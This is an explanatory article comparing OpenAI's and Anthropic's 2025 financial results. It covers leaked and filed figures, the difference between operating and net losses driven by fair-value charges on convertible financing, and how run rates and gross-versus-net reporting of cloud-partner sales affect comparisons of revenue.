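# OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 financial results compared

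## Where the two sets of 2025 figures come from

OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies that build large artificial intelligence models and sell access to them. OpenAI makes the chatbot ChatGPT and sells mainly to consumers. Anthropic makes the Claude models and sells mainly to businesses. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. *Anthropic’s leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth* (Nolan, 2026) reports that one of them, chief executive Dario Amodei, had left OpenAI after disagreements over its direction and governance. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that more than 1,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $1 million in the year to September 2026, and about 250 of those brought in at least $10 million each.

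Both companies were private throughout 2025, so American law did not require them to publish their accounts, and their results first became public through leaks. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Anthropic had revenue of nearly $4.6 billion and an operating loss of $8.06 billion. Anthropic has since published accounts in the prospectus for its stock market listing. OpenAI has not published any, so its figures are slightly less authoritative.

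### From revenue to net loss

In mid-June 2026, two writers reported OpenAI's 2025 loss within a day of each other, one as about $38.5 billion and the other as $21 billion. Both copied their figures correctly from the same accounts, but they used different lines of the income statement, which starts with sales and works down to a final profit or loss.

Suppose a company sells chatbot subscriptions and delivers $100 worth of service in one year. That $100 is its recognised revenue, meaning the sales that accounting rules allow it to count in that period. If a customer pays in December for service in January, the money counts in January. The company spends $60 on servers, $70 on staff and $20 on advertising, a total of $150. Subtracting these operating costs from revenue leaves an operating loss of $50.

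The lines further down cover tax and the company's financing. Say the company owes no tax and earns $2 of interest on its bank balance. It also borrowed $40 earlier from an investor, under a note that the investor can swap for shares. The company has become more valuable since then, and those shares are now worth $70. The company therefore raises the liability in its books from $40 to $70 and records the $30 difference as a loss. Accountants call this a fair-value charge, and no cash leaves the company. An operating loss of $50, less $2 of interest, plus the $30 charge, gives a net loss of $78.

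One more step matters for OpenAI: if outsiders hold stakes in the company's subsidiaries, accountants assign part of the loss to them. In the example, if they assign $8 to outsiders, the remaining $70 is the net loss attributable to the company. PitchBook (2026), a financial data firm, contrasted OpenAI's "multi-entity restructure" with Anthropic, which it described as a single corporate entity.

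Both companies recorded large fair-value charges in 2025, which made their net losses much larger than their operating losses. Recognised revenue also differs from the run rate that AI companies often quote, which scales recent sales up to a full year.

### The leak of OpenAI's accounts

Ed Zitron, who writes the newsletter *Where's Your Ed At*, published OpenAI's figures on 15 June 2026 in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026). The article draws on audited financial documents and gives the income statements for 2024 and 2025 line by line. It also covers some of OpenAI's dealings with Microsoft and SoftBank, two of its large investors, and part of its balance sheet, which showed just over $50 billion of assets at the end of 2025, almost half of it in cash.

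Zitron is a well-known critic of the AI industry, so his word alone would be reason for caution. He sells subscriptions to a series of "Hater's Guides", and in the same post he called OpenAI's financial condition "deeply concerning" and asked readers to send him the audited accounts of any major AI lab. But he reported that the *Financial Times* had independently verified the documents, and Edwards (2026), in *OpenAI’s financials have leaked, showing $21 billion in losses*, wrote that the newspaper had also obtained copies. The *Financial Times* has no stake in Zitron's argument and would risk its reputation by vouching for a forgery.

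The figures are also arithmetically consistent. Zitron's four cost categories for 2025 total $33.98 billion. Subtracting that from revenue of $13.07 billion gives a loss of $20.91 billion, which matches the $20.92 billion he reported to within rounding. The 2024 figures add up equally well.

Zitron's transcription of the numbers deserves more trust than his commentary, because the verification does not cover his emphasis or his reading of the accounts. The "nearly 8X" in his headline is the growth in the net loss attributable to the company, from $5.09 billion to $38.53 billion. The operating loss grew about 2.4 times. Zitron also described the loss assigned to outside holders as a removal of costs, though he wrote that he did not know what it meant. OpenAI bore the same expenses either way, and the line only divides the resulting loss among owners, like the $8 in the example above.

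### Anthropic's draft and its public filing

Anthropic's figures came out in stages. The first stage was on 1 June 2026, two weeks before the OpenAI leak, when Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1 to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. An S-1 is the registration statement a company files before it sells shares to the public. The first such sale is its initial public offering (IPO). Submitting a draft confidentially lets SEC staff review it and ask for changes before investors or competitors can read it. The announcement contained no financial figures.

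The draft stayed private for almost four months, until Reuters published details from it on 28 September. According to Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, Reuters reporter Echo Wang had reviewed the document, and Anthropic declined to comment to the agency. Wang reported 2025 revenue of nearly $4.6 billion, a net loss of $42 billion, and an operating loss of $8.06 billion, up from $2.98 billion in 2024.

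*Leaked Anthropic IPO filing reveals $8B operating loss, rapid revenue growth* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the *Financial Times* published its own account the same evening. The newspaper also put sales for the second quarter of 2026 at $11.5 billion. A draft from 1 June cannot have contained results for a quarter that ended on 30 June, so the newspaper must have had later material. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) mentions earlier leaks from drafts of the filing and from pitches to prospective investors.

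Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on 26 October and includes interim accounts up to the end of June 2026. *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) noted several blanks in the filing, including the share price range and Anthropic's total compute commitments. Compute commitments are contracts to buy or lease, in future years, the chips, servers and cloud services that train and run AI models. On 2 November, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) added third-quarter results, with revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million.

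Anthropic later published its S-1, so anyone can check the leaked figures against it. The leaks were very accurate on past results. Reuters had reported a net loss of $42 billion, and the public S-1 showed $41.97 billion, with revenue unchanged. Second-quarter sales, first reported as $11.5 billion, were $11.555 billion, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Reuters had also found at least $518 billion of infrastructure commitments in the June draft, but the November amendment put purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion, including contracts that Anthropic signed after September. The draft is therefore a good guide to 2025 results but a poor one to future spending, because Anthropic was still taking on new obligations.

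### The headline figures

All of OpenAI's figures in the table come from the audited statements that Zitron published. Anthropic's revenue for both years and its 2025 net loss come from the public S-1, as reported in IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). Its operating losses come from Reuters' account of the draft.

| US$ billion | OpenAI 2024 | OpenAI 2025 | Anthropic 2024 | Anthropic 2025 |
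|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 (leaked) | 13.07 (leaked) | 0.386 (filed) | 4.6 (filed) |
| Operating loss | 8.78 (leaked) | 20.92 (leaked) | 2.98 (leaked draft) | 8.06 (leaked draft) |
| Net loss | 8.84 (leaked) | 60.35 (leaked) | below about 8.4 (estimate) | 41.97 (filed) |

Anthropic's net loss for 2024 is an upper limit, calculated from Deutscher's statement that the 2025 loss was more than five times as large. Its operating loss for 2025 comes from a leaked draft, a weaker source than a filing, but it fits the filed numbers closely. Reuters reported operating expenses of $12.65 billion, and subtracting the $8.06 billion loss leaves revenue of $4.59 billion. Applying Nolan's growth rate of 1,088% to the filed 2024 revenue of $386 million also gives $4.59 billion. The operating loss in the public S-1 probably won't differ by much.

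News summaries of these figures are less reliable than the figures themselves. Edwards wrote that OpenAI spent $2.37 to bring in each dollar of revenue in 2024 and $1.60 in 2025, but those were its operating losses per dollar of revenue. It actually spent $3.37 and $2.60. Nolan wrote in her September article that Anthropic was "burning cash" and had lost $42 billion, but about $34 billion of that loss was a non-cash fair-value charge.

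### What an audit and a public filing add

Auditors are outside accountants who test a sample of transactions, confirm balances with banks and business partners, and question management's estimates. They then give an opinion on whether the accounts present the company's finances fairly, in all important respects, under the accounting rules. A favorable opinion is strong evidence that the revenue exists and that the company hasn't left out a large cost, but weaker evidence that its figures are comparable with another company's, because the rules leave room for judgement. Two firms can make the same kind of sale through a cloud partner, record different amounts of revenue from it, and both pass their audits.

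The 2025 figures for both companies are audited. OpenAI's come from Zitron's audited documents, and Anthropic's come from its S-1, for which the SEC requires audited annual accounts. Anthropic's quarterly results for 2026 are unaudited, as Rijo noted of the interim statements in the November amendment.

The larger difference is legal. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares can sue if the registration statement, when it took effect, contained a false statement of an important fact or left out a fact it needed. They do not have to prove that the company meant to mislead them. Directors and underwriters, the banks that sell the shares, can escape liability by showing that they investigated with reasonable care, and the auditor is liable for the accounts it certified. Anthropic named 22 underwriters on the cover of its S-1, so many people with money at risk had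 reason to check the figures. Section 11 applies only to the version that takes effect, not to an earlier confidential draft such as the one Reuters saw.

The SEC does not guarantee that the figures are accurate. Its staff look for missing or unclear disclosure but do not re-audit the accounts. Anthropic had to print a warning on the cover that no regulator had "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

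OpenAI prepared the leaked accounts and an auditor examined them, but a journalist chose which parts to publish. Nobody is liable to investors under Section 11 for the published figures, even if he miscopied a line or left out an important qualification.

Most of what Zitron left out is in the notes, the section at the back of a set of accounts where a company explains how it arrived at its numbers. He wrote in June that the documents were detailed and that he needed time to work through them. His post does not include OpenAI's policy for recognising revenue, which a reader would need to see how the company counts sales made through Microsoft. He also doesn't explain how OpenAI valued the financing behind its $41.55 billion fair-value charge, or identify the outside holders that took on $21.8 billion of the 2025 net loss.

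The published operating loss and fair-value charge total $62.47 billion, but the net loss was $60.35 billion, so other items must have reduced the loss by about $2.1 billion. Zitron called these items "minor" and named only interest as an example. The post also omits the auditor's report, where an auditor would record any doubt about a company's ability to stay in business.

As Edwards noted, OpenAI had already filed confidentially with the SEC for an IPO by the time of the leak. SEC rules require a company that files a confidential draft to publish its registration statement at least 15 days before it starts presenting the shares to investors. OpenAI's notes and accounting policies should be public by then.

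## Which loss to compare

OpenAI's operating loss in 2025 was $20.92 billion and Anthropic's was $8.06 billion, so OpenAI lost about 2.6 times as much from running its business, on almost three times the revenue. Some headlines made Anthropic's loss look twice as large as OpenAI's because they used different measures. The $21 billion reported for OpenAI in June 2026 was an operating loss, while the $42 billion reported for Anthropic in September was a net loss, most of which was a fair-value charge.

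OpenAI's income statement has three totals that a journalist could fairly call its loss: $20.92 billion, $60.35 billion and $38.53 billion. Anthropic's has two, $8.06 billion and $41.97 billion. Depending on which total is used for each company, OpenAI lost anywhere from half as much as Anthropic to seven and a half times as much.

OpenAI's $38.53 billion loss is especially misleading because it is so close to Anthropic's $41.97 billion. OpenAI's figure excludes $21.8 billion of losses assigned to outside holders, and the published accounts of Anthropic's results mention no such deduction. Before the deduction, OpenAI's net loss was 44% larger than Anthropic's.

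Anthropic's operating loss was $1.76 for each dollar of revenue, slightly more than OpenAI's $1.60. These ratios depend on how each company counts sales made through partners.

### From operating loss to net loss in 2025

The table lists both companies' income statement items in order. OpenAI's figures come from Zitron, and Anthropic's come from the leaked draft and the public S-1. A minus sign marks an item that reduced the loss.

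| 2025, US$ billion | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Operating loss | 20.92 | 8.06 |
| Fair-value charge | 41.55 | about 34 |
| Other items | −2.12 | small |
| Net loss | 60.35 | 41.97 |
| Loss assigned to outside holders | −21.82 | none reported |
| Net loss attributable to the company | 38.53 | 41.97 |

OpenAI's fair-value charge covers what the accounts call convertible interests and a warrant liability. A convertible interest is a stake that its holder can turn into ordinary shares. A warrant is a right to buy shares at a fixed price. If the fixed price is $10 and the shares are worth $30, the warrant is worth at least $20. A company that records a warrant as a liability must raise that liability as the shares gain value. OpenAI's other items include interest.

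Anthropic's charge has the same origin. According to Dina, Reuters traced it to financing that investors could exchange for shares and that had become more valuable. Adding the $34 billion charge to the operating loss gives $42.06 billion, compared with a filed net loss of $41.97 billion. The $34 billion is rounded, so it doesn't give an exact total for the remaining items, but together they probably came to less than $1 billion.

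About 40% of Anthropic's 2025 net loss came in the last three months of the year. A CNBC report quoted in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) put the loss for the first nine months at $25.1 billion, which leaves about $16.9 billion for the last three.

### How a rising valuation becomes a loss

Suppose a startup has 90 million shares, and investors value each at $10. It borrows $100 million from a new investor under a convertible note, which the investor can swap for 10 million shares. If those shares are counted, the startup has 100 million shares and a valuation of $1 billion.

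A year later, investors value the startup at $3 billion, or $30 a share. The noteholder could now swap the note for shares worth $300 million. The startup therefore raises the liability on its books from $100 million to $300 million and records the $200 million difference as a loss.

The charge in this example arises entirely because the startup's valuation rose. If the valuation had risen to $4 billion, the charge would have been $300 million. If it had later fallen from $3 billion to $2 billion, the startup would have recorded a gain of $100 million, and its reported result would have improved in a year when investors lost confidence in it.

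Conversion normally ends these charges. When the noteholder takes the shares, the startup removes the $300 million liability and records $300 million of new share capital. Later rises in the share price don't affect its income statement, because a company does not record a loss when its own ordinary shares gain value. Conversion doesn't reverse the earlier $200 million charge. That charge reduced shareholders' equity and the conversion adds $300 million, so equity rises by $100 million overall, which equals the cash the investor put in.

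Real notes are harder to value than this one. Many convert at a discount to the price of the next funding round, so they gain much less when the company's valuation rises sharply. Others pay interest or give the holder a right to repayment. A private company also has no market price for its shares, so it has to estimate their value. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a July 2026 analysis of what other companies' filings revealed about Anthropic, lists such valuations among the hardest judgements in auditing an AI company. The net losses are therefore less certain than the operating losses, even after an audit.

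Assuming that a valuation will triple in a year is extreme for most companies, but not for OpenAI and Anthropic. *Anthropic*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra, puts that company's valuation at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and $183 billion that September. OpenAI's rose from $157 billion in October 2024 to $500 billion a year later. Part of each increase was new money from investors, so the value of a single share rose by less.

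### OpenAI's outside holders and its restructuring

OpenAI's accounts then divide the net loss among owners. A company that controls a subsidiary includes all of the subsidiary's revenue and costs in its accounts, even if it owns only part of it. If the company owns 60% of a subsidiary that loses $100 million, its accounts show the whole $100 million as a net loss and then assign $40 million to the other owners, whom accountants call noncontrolling interests.

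In 2025 OpenAI assigned $17.87 billion of its net loss to "noncontrolling members capital" and $3.95 billion to "redeemable noncontrolling interests". In 2024 it had only the first item, which reduced a net loss of $8.84 billion by $3.74 billion.

Zitron did not explain these deductions, but OpenAI's legal history suggests who the holders were. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, which cannot sell shares. In 2019 it created a for-profit arm, controlled by the nonprofit, to raise money. That arm included limited liability companies, whose owners are called members in American law. Microsoft, other investors and employees held stakes in the arm without controlling it, so "noncontrolling members" describes them well. The 2024 deduction was most likely their share of that year's loss. "Redeemable" usually means that holders can, under certain conditions, require the company to buy back their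 stake. Only the notes to OpenAI's accounts could confirm who the holders were.

On 28 October 2025 OpenAI completed a restructuring that turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. This kind of company issues shares like an ordinary one but has a public purpose written into its charter. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and received about 26% of the shares. Microsoft received about 27%.

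OpenAI's for-profit arm was already six years old in 2025, and the nonprofit still controls it. A change of legal form doesn't by itself create a loss as large as that year's $41.55 billion charge. Zitron therefore oversimplifies in writing that OpenAI "converted from a non-profit to a for-profit entity" in 2025 and that this led to the charge.

The rise in OpenAI's valuation is a better explanation. OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024, and press reports at the time described the investors' stakes as convertible into ordinary shares once the company had restructured. Such financing becomes more valuable as the company does, and OpenAI would have had to record the increase until conversion. Cape Fear Advisors also attributed the gap between OpenAI's operating and net losses to the revaluation of convertible financing.

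If this reading is right, both of the lower lines in OpenAI's accounts should look different in 2026. Interests that have become ordinary shares no longer produce fair-value charges. Investors who used to own part of a subsidiary now own shares in OpenAI Group, so the company should attribute less of its loss to outsiders. The outsiders' portion fell from 42% of the net loss in 2024 to 36% in 2025, although the restructuring was in effect for only the last two months of 2025 and other changes may have contributed. The loss attributable to OpenAI could therefore grow in 2026 even if its net loss stays the same.

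### Anthropic's charges in 2026

Anthropic's fair-value charges became far larger in 2026, while its operating loss almost disappeared.

| US$ billion | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Operating loss | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Fair-value charge | 72.4 | 21.94 |
| Other items | about 7.6 | 0.79 |
| Net loss | 80.7 | 23.29 |

Nolan described the $80.7 billion loss as one of the largest any company has recorded in a half-year. EconoTimes' *PitchBook says accounting drives Anthropic's $80.7 billion loss* (2026) summarises a television interview in which a PitchBook analyst attributed the loss to Anthropic's convertible notes, which had gained value along with the company. Sacra puts Anthropic's valuation at $380 billion in February 2026 and $965 billion in May.

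Anthropic's business was improving in the same months. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. Customers were buying more from the company than ever, and investors had more than doubled its valuation, so judging it by its net loss would have given the false impression that it was collapsing.

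The third quarter followed the same pattern on a smaller scale. Anthropic returned to an operating loss of $567 million, but a fair-value charge made up 94% of its $23.29 billion net loss. In Sacra's breakdown, these charges cover "derivative liabilities" as well as notes. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on the price of something else, in this case probably Anthropic's shares. For the nine months to September, ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reported a net loss of $104 billion, including $94 billion of such charges.

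About $7.6 billion of Anthropic's net loss in the first half of 2026, shown in the row of other items, was neither an operating loss nor a fair-value charge. Anthropic also earned $1.1 billion of interest in those six months (Kedrosky, 2026, *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1*), which reduced the net loss, so the remaining charges must have come to about $8.7 billion. Neither Nolan nor Sacra identifies them. They could include interest on the notes, costs of issuing new financing or tax, but not the costs of running the business, which the operating loss already includes. Subtracting the fair-value charge from the net loss therefore does not give the operating loss. For the first half of 2026, it gives $8.3 billion, about twelve times the true figure.

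These charges should mostly end now that Anthropic is listed. Convertible notes commonly turn into shares at or before an IPO. If Anthropic's notes converted by its listing on 19 November 2026, its fourth-quarter accounts will include one last revaluation of them. At least one source of new notes should also end. Cape Fear Advisors reports that Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, gave it a credit facility that it could draw on by issuing convertible notes, or ordinary shares once it had listed.

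### Whether the charges mean anything

Some commentators dismiss the charges altogether. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that Anthropic is profitable and that its first-half loss only reflected the effect of a higher share price on notes that were "already de facto converted". He meant that everyone expected the holders to take shares, so the notes were debt in name only.

He is right about most of this. The charge used no cash, and Anthropic could not have avoided it by spending less. The noteholders were very unlikely to ask for their money back when the shares were worth many times as much. His claim that Anthropic was profitable is more doubtful. Its operations brought in cash during the first half, and it made a profit on its own adjusted measure, but it had an operating loss of $693 million under the accounting rules.

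However, the charge does record a real cost to the company's existing owners. Suppose the startup had borrowed its $100 million through an ordinary loan. At a valuation of $3 billion, and ignoring interest, its original shareholders' stake would be worth $2.9 billion after subtracting the debt. With the convertible note, they own 90 million of the 100 million shares, worth $2.7 billion. The $200 million difference equals the charge and goes to the noteholder.

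Part of this gain appears in the accounts of Anthropic's investors. Amazon put $8.0 billion into Anthropic's convertible notes between 2023 and 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon had $53.4 billion of pre-tax non-operating income in the second quarter of 2026, which Amazon attributed mainly to its investments in Anthropic. Its net income for the quarter was $62.6 billion.

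Cape Fear Advisors writes that "The investor's gain is the issuer's charge," which is true of notes that are still outstanding but not of every investment. Its example, a $12.3 billion gain that Amazon reported in the first quarter of 2026, came mainly from preferred stock. Anthropic would not normally record a charge when stock it has already issued becomes more valuable. Amazon's gains are therefore good evidence that noteholders did very well, but not of the size of Anthropic's charge.

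This difference between notes and stock is also the best reason to leave the charges out when comparing two businesses. Suppose the startup had instead sold the investor 10 million new shares for $100 million. The original shareholders would again end up with $2.7 billion and the investor with $300 million, but the startup would have recorded no charge. American accounting rules also allow companies to keep some convertible notes on their books at the amount they borrowed. The size of a fair-value charge therefore depends on both the type of contract a company signed and how much its investors gained.

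Anthropic's fair-value charges are still large enough to matter to its shareholders. From the start of 2025 to September 2026 they total about $128 billion, or roughly 13% of the company's May 2026 valuation. The notes weren't necessarily a bad deal for shareholders, since the noteholders took their risk when Anthropic was worth far less, and their money helped pay for its growth. The number of shares after conversion is a more direct measure of what shareholders gave up, because it determines what fraction of the company each holder owns.

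### Choosing the right loss

The right figure depends on the question.

| Question | Loss to use | OpenAI 2025, US$ billion | Anthropic 2025, US$ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far did the costs of running the business exceed its revenue? | Operating loss | 20.92 | 8.06 |
| What was the total loss, including changes in the value of financing? | Net loss | 60.35 | 41.97 |
| How much of that loss fell to the company's own owners? | Net loss attributable to the company | 38.53 | 41.97 |

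The operating loss is the best of the three for comparing the two businesses, because it leaves out the effects of how each company raised money and divided its ownership. None of the three measures the cash a company used. Even the operating loss includes non-cash costs, such as pay in shares, and Anthropic's operations generated $3.9 billion of cash in the first half of 2026 despite its operating loss.

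## Putting revenue on the same footing

OpenAI's recognised revenue for 2025 was $13.07 billion, 2.8 times Anthropic's $4.59 billion. The two companies count some sales through cloud partners differently, and treating those sales alike raises the multiple to about 3.1. Comparing one company's run rate with the other's recognised revenue causes a much larger error.

### Run rate and recognised revenue

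A company usually calculates its run rate by multiplying its latest month's sales by 12. A company that sold $750 million in December has a run rate of $9 billion, even if it sold far less in January.

Anthropic's run rate was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, according to a company announcement cited by Cape Fear Advisors. That was almost twice the revenue it recognised for the year. Its run rate a year earlier was $1 billion, according to the investment site inter.capital. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, wrote in January 2026 that her company's annualised revenue had passed $20 billion in 2025, up from $6 billion in 2024.

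| US$ billion | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic as a share of OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run rate, end of 2024 | 6 | 1 | 17% |
| Run rate, end of 2025 | just over 20 | about 9 | 45% |
| Recognised revenue, 2025 | 13.07 | 4.59 | 35% |

Comparing Anthropic's $9 billion run rate with OpenAI's $13.07 billion in recognised revenue would make Anthropic look 69% as large as OpenAI, about double the actual ratio of their 2025 revenues.

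Fast growth opens the gap between the two measures. Take a company that sells $10 million in January and grows by 20% a month. It sells $74 million in December, so its run rate is about $890 million, but its sales for the whole year add up to only $396 million. If monthly sales grow by a constant factor *g*, the relationship is:

recognised revenue ÷ year-end run rate = (1 − g⁻¹²) ÷ (12 × (1 − 1/g))

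If revenue grows 20% a month, the revenue recognised over the year is 44% of the year-end run rate. At 10% monthly growth it is 62%, and at 5% it is 78%. If sales are flat, the two figures are equal.

The formula also gives a rough check on the companies' claims. Anthropic's run rate rose from $1 billion to $9 billion in twelve months, or about 20% a month. Steady growth at that rate would have produced about $4.0 billion of recognised revenue. If sales had risen by the same dollar amount each month, the total would have been about $5.3 billion. Anthropic's actual revenue was $4.59 billion, which is between the two. The same calculation for OpenAI gives a range of $12.2 billion to $13.6 billion, and its actual revenue was $13.07 billion. Both companies' run rates are therefore consistent with their audited revenue.

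Most of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came in the second half of the year. Nolan reports $1.2 billion for the first half, which leaves about $3.4 billion for the second.

A company can calculate its run rate by annualizing revenue from a month, four weeks or a quarter, and the choice matters when sales are growing quickly. Morningstar's *OpenAI, Anthropic Highlight Revenue Gains as IPO Hype Builds* describes private companies' methods as opaque. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, First Read*, notes that Anthropic's S-1 put its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at 86 times that of the fourth quarter of 2024. That implies revenue of about $197 million in the earlier quarter, or $790 million annualized. Anthropic's stated run rate at the end of that quarter was about $1 billion, so it probably used a shorter and more recent period.

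A run rate is also based on the assumption that customers will repeat purchases they haven't promised to repeat. That is reasonable for subscriptions that mostly renew, but less so for customers who pay by use. Recognised revenue is the better measure for 2025 because it doesn't require this assumption.

### Gross and net reporting

Both companies sell some of their services through large cloud providers. Suppose a business pays $100 for Claude through Amazon's cloud marketplace, an online store where Amazon's customers can buy other companies' software and pay for it on their existing Amazon bill. Amazon keeps $16 and passes on $84. Under gross reporting, Anthropic counts $100 of revenue and $16 of cost. Under net reporting, it counts $84 of revenue and leaves out the $16. Either way, it has $84 left to pay for its other costs.

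American accounting rules require this choice to depend on which company controls the service before the customer receives it. That company is the principal, and it counts the full price as revenue. A company that only arranges the sale for someone else is an agent, and it counts only its fee. The rules list three signs of a principal: it has the main responsibility for providing the service, it bears the risk of unsold stock, and it can set the price. Applying these signs takes judgement, particularly for software, which has no stock in the ordinary sense.

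Anthropic classes itself as the principal in its marketplace sales because it sets the price and delivers the service, according to 金融界's *近半AI创收系于亚马逊与谷歌* (2026), a Chinese report on the draft S-1. The company also signs contracts directly with these customers, although the cloud provider collects their payments. Anthropic records the provider's cut as an operating cost, under sales, marketing and partnerships.

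Microsoft has been OpenAI's main cloud partner and sells OpenAI's models to its Azure cloud customers. City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up* reports that OpenAI counts some cloud sales net. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* puts OpenAI's recorded revenue at about 20 cents per dollar of partner sales. If Microsoft sets the price, runs the models and is responsible to the customer, Microsoft is the principal and OpenAI should count only what Microsoft pays it.

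Both companies could therefore be applying the same rule correctly to different contracts, which would also leave them with different costs. A company that keeps 84 cents of each dollar usually has to pay for the servers out of that. One that receives 20 cents while its partner runs the models has far fewer costs, so it could earn a similar profit.

### Adjusting the 2025 figures

The following formula converts Anthropic's revenue from gross to net:

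net revenue = R × (1 − s × c)

*R* is gross revenue, *s* is the share of it that comes through partners, and *c* is the fraction of each partner sale that the partner keeps.

Anthropic's revenue was $4.59 billion, and 47% of it came through Amazon and Google, according to the company's filing as reported by McEachran (2026) in *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*. Microsoft contributed little or nothing in 2025 because Anthropic signed its cloud agreement with Microsoft only in November. Anthropic paid its partners about $351 million in fees on $2.16 billion of sales, or roughly 16 cents per dollar, according to a Reuters calculation from the draft S-1 that 龙 relays in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*.

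Net revenue is therefore 4.59 × (1 − 0.47 × 0.1625), which comes to about $4.24 billion.

| Anthropic, 2025, US$ billion | Gross, as reported | Net |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.59 | 4.24 |
| Operating costs | 12.65 | 12.30 |
| Operating loss | 8.06 | 8.06 |
| Operating loss per dollar of revenue | $1.76 | $1.90 |
| Operating costs per dollar of revenue | $2.76 | $2.90 |

The adjustment subtracts $351 million from both revenue and costs, so the operating loss stays the same. Because revenue is smaller, every ratio to revenue changes, and the loss becomes a larger percentage of revenue.

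The partners' cut is the least certain input because it comes from Reuters' calculation, but the result isn't very sensitive to it. If the partners had kept 25 cents per dollar, net revenue would have been $4.05 billion.

The reporting method also affects gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, mainly servers. Anthropic records partner fees outside those direct costs, so under gross reporting the fees don't reduce its gross margin. If the servers for the $100 sale above cost $40, the gross margin is 60% under gross reporting but 52% under net reporting, because $44 of the $84 in revenue remains. Comparing the two companies' published gross margins without adjusting for this would overstate Anthropic's margin relative to OpenAI's.

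Raising OpenAI's revenue would also put both companies on a gross basis, but this takes more guesswork. Zitron reported that Microsoft paid OpenAI $303 million in 2025 but did not say what the money was for. If all of it was a 20% share of Microsoft's sales of OpenAI models, those sales came to about $1.5 billion. Counting them in full would add about $1.2 billion to both OpenAI's revenue and its costs.

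| Basis | OpenAI revenue, US$ billion | Anthropic revenue, US$ billion | OpenAI's revenue as a multiple of Anthropic's | OpenAI's operating loss per dollar | Anthropic's operating loss per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | 13.07 | 4.59 | 2.8 | $1.60 | $1.76 |
| Both net | 13.07 | 4.24 | 3.1 | $1.60 | $1.90 |
| Both gross (estimate) | about 14.3 | 4.59 | 3.1 | about $1.47 | $1.76 |

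On either common basis, Anthropic lost about 30 cents more than OpenAI per dollar of revenue, compared with 16 cents more on the reported figures. The net row assumes that OpenAI already counts all its partner sales net. City AM reports this only for certain cloud sales, so OpenAI's net revenue could be somewhat lower than shown.

The adjustment mattered much less in earlier years. Sales through cloud partners made up 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 and 32% in 2024, according to 金融界. The share then almost stopped rising. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) puts it at 48% for the first half of 2026.

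### OpenAI's complaint

OpenAI has argued that gross reporting makes Anthropic look much bigger than it is. In April 2026, *The Verge* published a memo to staff from Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer. According to Gizmodo, Dresser objected to Anthropic "grossing up" its revenue-sharing agreements with Google and Amazon, and said this overstated its $30 billion run rate by about $8 billion. Subtracting that amount would put Anthropic at about $22 billion, behind OpenAI's reported $24 billion.

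The partner fees in the draft S-1 are too low to justify cutting Anthropic's $30 billion run rate by $8 billion, or 27%. If 48% of Anthropic's sales went through partners, a correction that large would require those partners to have kept about 56 cents of every dollar they sold. In 2025 they kept about 16 cents. At that rate, the overstatement would be about $2.3 billion, and Anthropic's run rate would have been $27.7 billion, still ahead of OpenAI's.

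Dresser wrote her memo five months before the fees became public, so she may have assumed a larger cut. The partners' terms could also have changed in early 2026, but her figure would be right only if their cut had more than tripled.

She also argued that OpenAI's own measure was closer to what a public company would have to report. Morningstar disagreed, writing that it was "not quite there". OpenAI's measure was net, but it was still a run rate, and public companies have to report recognised revenue.

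Reuters reported in June that OpenAI had repeated the complaint to investors and employees, saying the practice inflated Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars. That was wrong for 2025, when the whole difference was about $351 million, but it is more plausible for 2026. If the fee stayed the same, Anthropic's $33.2 billion of revenue for the first nine months would include about $2.6 billion that went to partners.

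Anthropic replied that it follows established accounting practice and counts the full amount because it is the principal in these sales. Futurum Group had expected the SEC to examine this question closely in its review. Cape Fear Advisors noted that Anthropic still counted marketplace sales gross in its public S-1. SEC staff could have asked for a change, so the use of this treatment in the public filing is good evidence that it is within the rules.

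OpenAI's complaint is therefore right that the two companies' revenues are not directly comparable, but it greatly exaggerates the size of the problem.

### Payments from OpenAI's investors

OpenAI's revenue may not last even if it was recorded correctly, partly because some of the money came from its own investors. Zitron reported that SoftBank paid the company $867 million in 2025, in addition to Microsoft's $303 million. Cape Fear Advisors treats both payments as revenue, which would make them about 9% of OpenAI's total.

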